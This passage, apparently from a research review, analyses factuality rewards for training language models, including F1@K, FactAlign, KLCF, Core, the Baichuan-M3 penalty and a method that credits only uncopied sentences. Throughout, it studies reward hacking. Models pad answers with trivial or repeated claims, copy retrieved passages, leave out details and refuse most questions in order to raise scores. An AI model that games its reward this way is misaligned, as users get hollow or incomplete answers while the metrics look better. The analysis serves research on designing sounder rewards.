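True filler counts towards F1@64's target of 64 claims. For the untrained Llama's typical answer in Chen and colleagues' experiment, adding one true filler claim raises F1@64 by 0.014 and precision by 0.010, so F1@64 rewards padding more. A claim also needs only a 21% chance of being true to be worth including under F1@64, compared with 52% under precision.

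### How much depends on K

*HalluLens* reports that GPT-4 Turbo scores 95.0 on LongFact with a target of $K = 64$ supported claims, but only 66.4 with $K = 178$. Both scores fit an answer with about 93 supported claims out of 103. Under the lower target, a model writing such answers would raise its expected score only by adding claims that are at least 90% likely to be supported, whereas under the higher target any claim with more than a one-in-three chance would help.

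Evaluators often set $K$ to the median number of claims in the answers they are comparing, so one model's score depends on the others. Amatya and colleagues scored the same biographies with values of $K$ from several pools of models. The untrained Llama got 0.331 at $K = 29$ and 0.442 at $K = 5$. The value of 5 came from a pool of twelve models that included five versions of FAITH, whose answers of a few words lowered $K$ for every model in the pool. The order of the models hardly changed across values of $K$, but FactGRPO's one significant gain disappeared when $K$ rose from 20 to 23.

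The limit on recall can also hide lost detail. FactGRPO's biographies averaged about two fewer supported claims than the untrained Llama's, yet its recall at $K = 20$ was almost the same, 0.466 compared with Llama's 0.472. Together with the average counts, these figures imply that an average of about 2.6 supported claims per Llama answer came after the twentieth and did not add to recall, compared with 0.8 for FactGRPO. FactGRPO had the highest F1@K of all the models.

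### Training on F1@K

*FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) used F1@100 to label answers for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a training method that needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each answer. Answers that scored above 0.75 were labeled good, though Amatya and colleagues describe the threshold as the model's own average score. Even an answer with no false claims needs more than 60 claims to score above 0.75.

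A second part of the training loss labels each sentence by the minimum rule, so a sentence is good only if the verifier supports every claim in it. This part has twice the weight of the other. It therefore encourages caution, unlike the label for the whole answer, which favours length.

The paper's formula for recall counts all statements, supported or not. Under that formula, an answer with ten correct statements has an F1@100 of 0.18, and adding ten false ones raises it to 0.29. Under the usual definition, adding them lowers the score to 0.17. The formula may be a misprint, since Huang and Chen say they evaluate with SAFE's procedure.

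Amatya and colleagues compared the released FactAlign model with the Llama-3-8B-Instruct model it started from, on 190 LongFact questions. Supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4 per answer and unsupported ones fell from 14.7 to 12.0, while the total number of claims stayed at about 46. A good repair should replace unsupported claims with supported ones in this way, without making answers longer.

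F1@100 is probably not the reason, though. The original training also included general preference data about which answers people find helpful. When Huang and Chen left that data out for a smaller model, gemma-2b, its F1@100 fell slightly, from 61.7 to 61.3. Amatya and colleagues also trained gemma-2b without it, and the score fell from 42.8 to 40.1. Their model made more claims per hundred words, 10.0 instead of 7.7, but unsupported claims grew faster than supported ones. That is consistent with a low threshold for including claims, though the sentence labels should have worked against it.

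### A checklist of expected facts

A list of facts can identify which ones an answer is missing, while a target number can't. The KLCF method of Li and colleagues builds a list for each training question from the base model's existing knowledge. The base model answers the question, and an extractor splits the answer into claims. A larger model checks the claims against Wikipedia, then removes duplicates and unimportant facts from the supported ones. For Qwen2.5-14B, this leaves about 11 facts per question out of 38.

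During training, a verifier marks each listed fact as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. If $C$ facts are consistent and $X$ contradicted, out of $N$ on the list, the main part of the reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{4} \cdot \frac{C}{N} + \frac{1}{4} \cdot \frac{C}{C+X} + \frac{1}{2}\, \bar{t}$$

Another trained model estimates the probability that each claim in the answer is true, whether or not the claim is listed, and $\bar{t}$ is the average of these probabilities. The first term is recall, the second is precision on the listed facts, and the third is an average over the model's own claims.

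Suppose an answer states seven of eleven listed facts correctly, contradicts none, and has 40 claims with an average truth probability of 0.9. Stating another listed fact correctly adds 0.023 to the score through the recall term alone, while a filler claim with a truth probability of 0.99 adds 0.001. Including a listed fact raises the expected score if the fact is more than about 64% likely to be true, compared with 90% for any other claim. The model doesn't have access to the list, so it has to learn which kinds of facts tend to be on it.

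Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B with different weights on the three terms. The table shows recall and precision on LongWiki, a set of questions that need long answers drawn from Wikipedia. It also shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model to the untrained one on LongFact.

| Weights on recall, listed precision and truth | Recall@32 | Precision | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.661 | 0.435 | – |
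| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.678 | 0.424 | 95.0% |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 0.681 | 0.552 | 94.6% |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 0.434 | 0.679 | 49.2% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.369 | 0.724 | 36.8% |

Rewarding the average alone (last row) nearly halved recall, which is a clearer case of omission than most of the precision runs discussed earlier. Adding precision on the listed facts (the row above) restored only a little recall. Every run that kept its recall had a recall term in the reward, and the one with weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 also gained precision.

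The win rates are weaker evidence that the answers were better. GPT-4.1 ranked the answers by factuality and comprehensiveness, so padding may have helped a long answer win. Li and colleagues did not count filler claims. The checklist also can't include a fact that the base model never states, even if the reader needs it.

### Removing repeated and trivial claims

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, showed that a model can get a high precision score with little knowledge. They fine-tuned two models to write biographies full of obvious statements or repetition. One was GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that knows few facts about most people. Its obvious statements scored 82.2% on FActScore, while ordinary biographies by the much larger Mistral-7B scored 54.0%.

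The proposed repair, Core, selects which claims to score before the verifier checks them. It weights each claim by how surprising it is, $-\log P(\text{claim} \mid \text{commonplaces})$, where commonplaces are statements such as "the subject is a person". Among sets of claims in which none implies another, it then picks the one with the highest total weight. If an answer says that Mary Anning was a person, was born in England and was born in Lyme Regis, only the last claim should remain. The final score is the precision of the selected claims.

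| Biographies | FActScore | With Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, obvious statements | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetition | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious statements | 82.2% | 0.7% |

Core also penalizes a form of hedging. An answer that says a coin landed both heads and tails would normally get credit for one of its two claims. Core can keep the combined claim instead of its two parts, and the score is then zero.

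Repetition becomes a serious problem only when something rewards it. On ordinary answers, the filter makes little difference. *DnDScore* (2024) reports that it changes FActScore by at most two percent for most ways of splitting the text, and by almost four percent for one.

Core still has two weaknesses. It compares claims with commonplaces about the subject but does not check whether they answer the question, unless the designer turns on an optional relevance check. Without that check, Core would keep many facts about immigration law, because they are neither repetitive nor obvious from the statement that Leon Wildes is a person. The final score is also still a precision, so an answer containing only one specific true claim gets full marks. Jiang and colleagues tested Core as a measure and did not train a model to maximise it.

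### Weighting errors against the rest of the answer

*Baichuan-M3* (2026), the technical report on a medical model, describes both ways an average can fail. A model can pad its answers with true but low-value statements ("redundancy-induced dilution") or shorten them to avoid penalties ("penalty-induced conservatism"). The Baichuan team added a penalty for errors to a rubric reward and tried to make the penalty resistant to both.

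To limit dilution, they group claims with similar meanings and keep one from each group. Claim $k$ then gets a weight $w_k$, and the penalty is

$$R_{\text{fact}} = -\frac{\sum_k w_k u_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $u_k$ is 1 if the evidence refutes the claim or leaves it uncertain, and 0 otherwise.

Grouping removes the benefit of repetition, but the weights are less convincing. A claim's weight is its greatest similarity to any sentence in the answer, which measures how fully a sentence expresses the claim, not whether the patient needs it. A filler claim with its own sentence should get a weight close to 1, while an error in a long sentence about something else may get less. If the weights are equal, varied filler still lowers the penalty as much as it lowers a plain error rate.

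To keep the model from becoming too cautious, the team multiplies the penalty for errors by a factor that depends on the answer's rubric score. The factor is below 0.01 at a rubric score of 0.75, 0.5 at 0.85 and above 0.99 at 0.95. The model can therefore learn to cover the rubric before the penalty becomes large.

This can give the model a new reason to omit things. If a fifth of an answer's claims are wrong, its total reward is 0.785 with a rubric score of 0.80 but 0.715 with a score of 0.90, because the penalty applies almost in full at the higher score. The model would get a higher reward by leaving out something the rubric asks for. The problem disappears when the error rate is below 8%, and the training curves in the report stay at or below about that level.

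With this penalty, the share of refuted claims fell from 4.7% to 2.5% and the share of uncertain ones from 3.6% to 2.1%, while the HealthBench score fell only from 66.2 to 65.1. In a separate comparison, a simple penalty on the error rate reduced errors about as much but lowered the HealthBench score far more. That comparison changed both the weights and the factor, so the factor alone may explain the difference. The evaluation also divides errors by the number of claims, so adding correct claims would lower the reported rates too.

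### Crediting only what the model writes itself

Models that answer from retrieved passages can also produce supported text easily by copying the passages. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO, using the share of sentences that the passages support as the reward. The copied share of the model's text rose from 39% to 73%, and its answers shrank from 74 words to 14. The share of expected short answers found in its responses fell from 45.5% to 27.6%, so rewarding the average had caused both copying and omission.

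Their method gives a sentence credit only if it passes three tests:

- **Copying:** less than half of the sentence consists of verbatim matches of five or more words.
- **Emptiness:** the verifier does not accept the sentence when it sees only the question. "The song was released" fails if the question is about a song.
- **Support:** the verifier gives the sentence more than a 50% probability of being supported by the passages. Credit then rises from 0 at 50% to 1 at certainty.

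The method also gives each sentence its own GRPO advantage, which is positive if the sentence's credit is above the average for all sentences sampled for that question, so a copied sentence can no longer benefit from appearing in a good answer. The token that ends an answer has an advantage of zero, so training gives no direct reward for stopping early.

The table shows averages for Qwen3.5-9B over five sets of questions. The first two columns of numbers cover only sentences the model wrote itself, and "empty" is the share that failed the emptiness test.

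| Training | Unsupported | Supported per answer | Empty | Refusals | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.2 | 28% | 5% | 97 |
| Share of supported sentences, with KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.0 | 32% | 23% | 83 |
| The same, with a penalty for copying | 0.9% | 1.2 | 82% | 80% | 29 |
| Separate support score for each sentence | 3.1% | 2.2 | 26% | 12% | 92 |
| All three tests | 2.9% | 3.0 | 13% | 0.2% | 109 |

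The penalty for copying produced the lowest error rate, but only because the model refused to answer most questions. Penalizing one shortcut still left the model able to use others. The full method is the only one in the table that both reduced errors and increased supported sentences. Removing the emptiness test raised the share of empty sentences from 13% to 19% and doubled the error rate on one set of questions not used in training.

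Answers gained many supported sentences but became only slightly more complete. Across four models and five sets of questions, supported sentences rose by a median of 46%, while average coverage of the reference answers rose from 45.0% to 46.8%. Coverage may have risen so little partly because some of the new sentences replaced copied ones, and because reference answers leave out plenty of useful material. But none of the three tests measures whether a sentence helps to answer the question, so some of the growth may be padding in the model's own words.

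Two language models compared whole answers and rated the trained models about equal to the untrained ones. Pham and colleagues point out that their copying test misses close paraphrases and that the trained models refuse less often even when the passages don't contain an answer.

### Charging for length

A penalty on every word, which seems the most direct way to stop padding, discourages whatever text earns the least reward per word. That text may be filler, or it may be a needed detail that the rest of the reward doesn't measure.

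Besides the terms above, KLCF's reward includes a length penalty that starts at 850 tokens and rises linearly to 1 at 2,048. Each extra token in that range lowers the reward by about 0.0008. In the earlier example, a listed fact added 0.023 to the reward, enough to offset the penalty on 27 tokens, or roughly one sentence. The filler claim added enough to offset only one token. For long answers, the penalty therefore removes filler and leaves room for listed facts. It also removes needed details that are missing from the list, because they add no more reward than filler.

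Under a plain average, a length penalty can make the model drop needed details before filler. The model can often be surer of true filler than of a specific fact, so filler raises the average more and is more likely to outweigh the penalty. With a rubric, the penalty discourages guesses at hidden criteria that are unlikely to succeed. If a sentence that meets one of 25 criteria earns 0.04 and each sentence is penalized 0.01, a guess is worthwhile only when its chance of success is above 25%. However, a warning that the patient needs but no criterion mentions also lowers the score by 0.01. Nor can a length penalty direct the model to what matters, which may be why halving the length limit in the ProRubric experiments made answers shorter but hardly more appropriate.

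### Four additions to the same answer

To compare the repairs, we add one claim to an answer with five claims, four of them supported. The table shows how much each score changes when the new claim is a needed fact, true filler, a repetition of a supported claim or a false statement. For KLCF, we assume that the list has ten facts, including the four supported claims and the needed fact, and that the truth estimates are always right. For the Baichuan penalty, we assume equal weights and a factor of 1.

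| Rule | Needed fact | True filler | Repetition | False claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | +0.033 | +0.033 | +0.033 | −0.133 |
| Average with length penalty, $\gamma = 10$ | +0.134 | +0.134 | +0.134 | +0.048 |
| F1@10 | +0.092 | +0.092 | +0.092 | −0.033 |
| KLCF | +0.042 | +0.017 | +0.017 | −0.067 |
| Core | +0.033 | +0.033, or 0 if obvious | 0 | −0.133 |
| Baichuan penalty | +0.033 | +0.033 | 0 | −0.133 |
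| Average with a charge of 0.02 per claim | +0.013 | +0.013 | +0.013 | −0.153 |
| Average that counts only relevant claims as supported | +0.033 | −0.133 | +0.033 | −0.133 |

Only KLCF and the relevance filter in the last row reliably reward the needed fact more than filler. The filter penalizes filler as much as an error, but it still gives the model no incentive to mention a doubtful fact, and it can remove relevant claims by mistake. KLCF penalizes leaving out a listed fact but still slightly rewards filler and repetition. Combining a checklist with a relevance filter and Core's removal of repeated claims would cover all four columns, but it would add three models whose mistakes the policy could learn to exploit.
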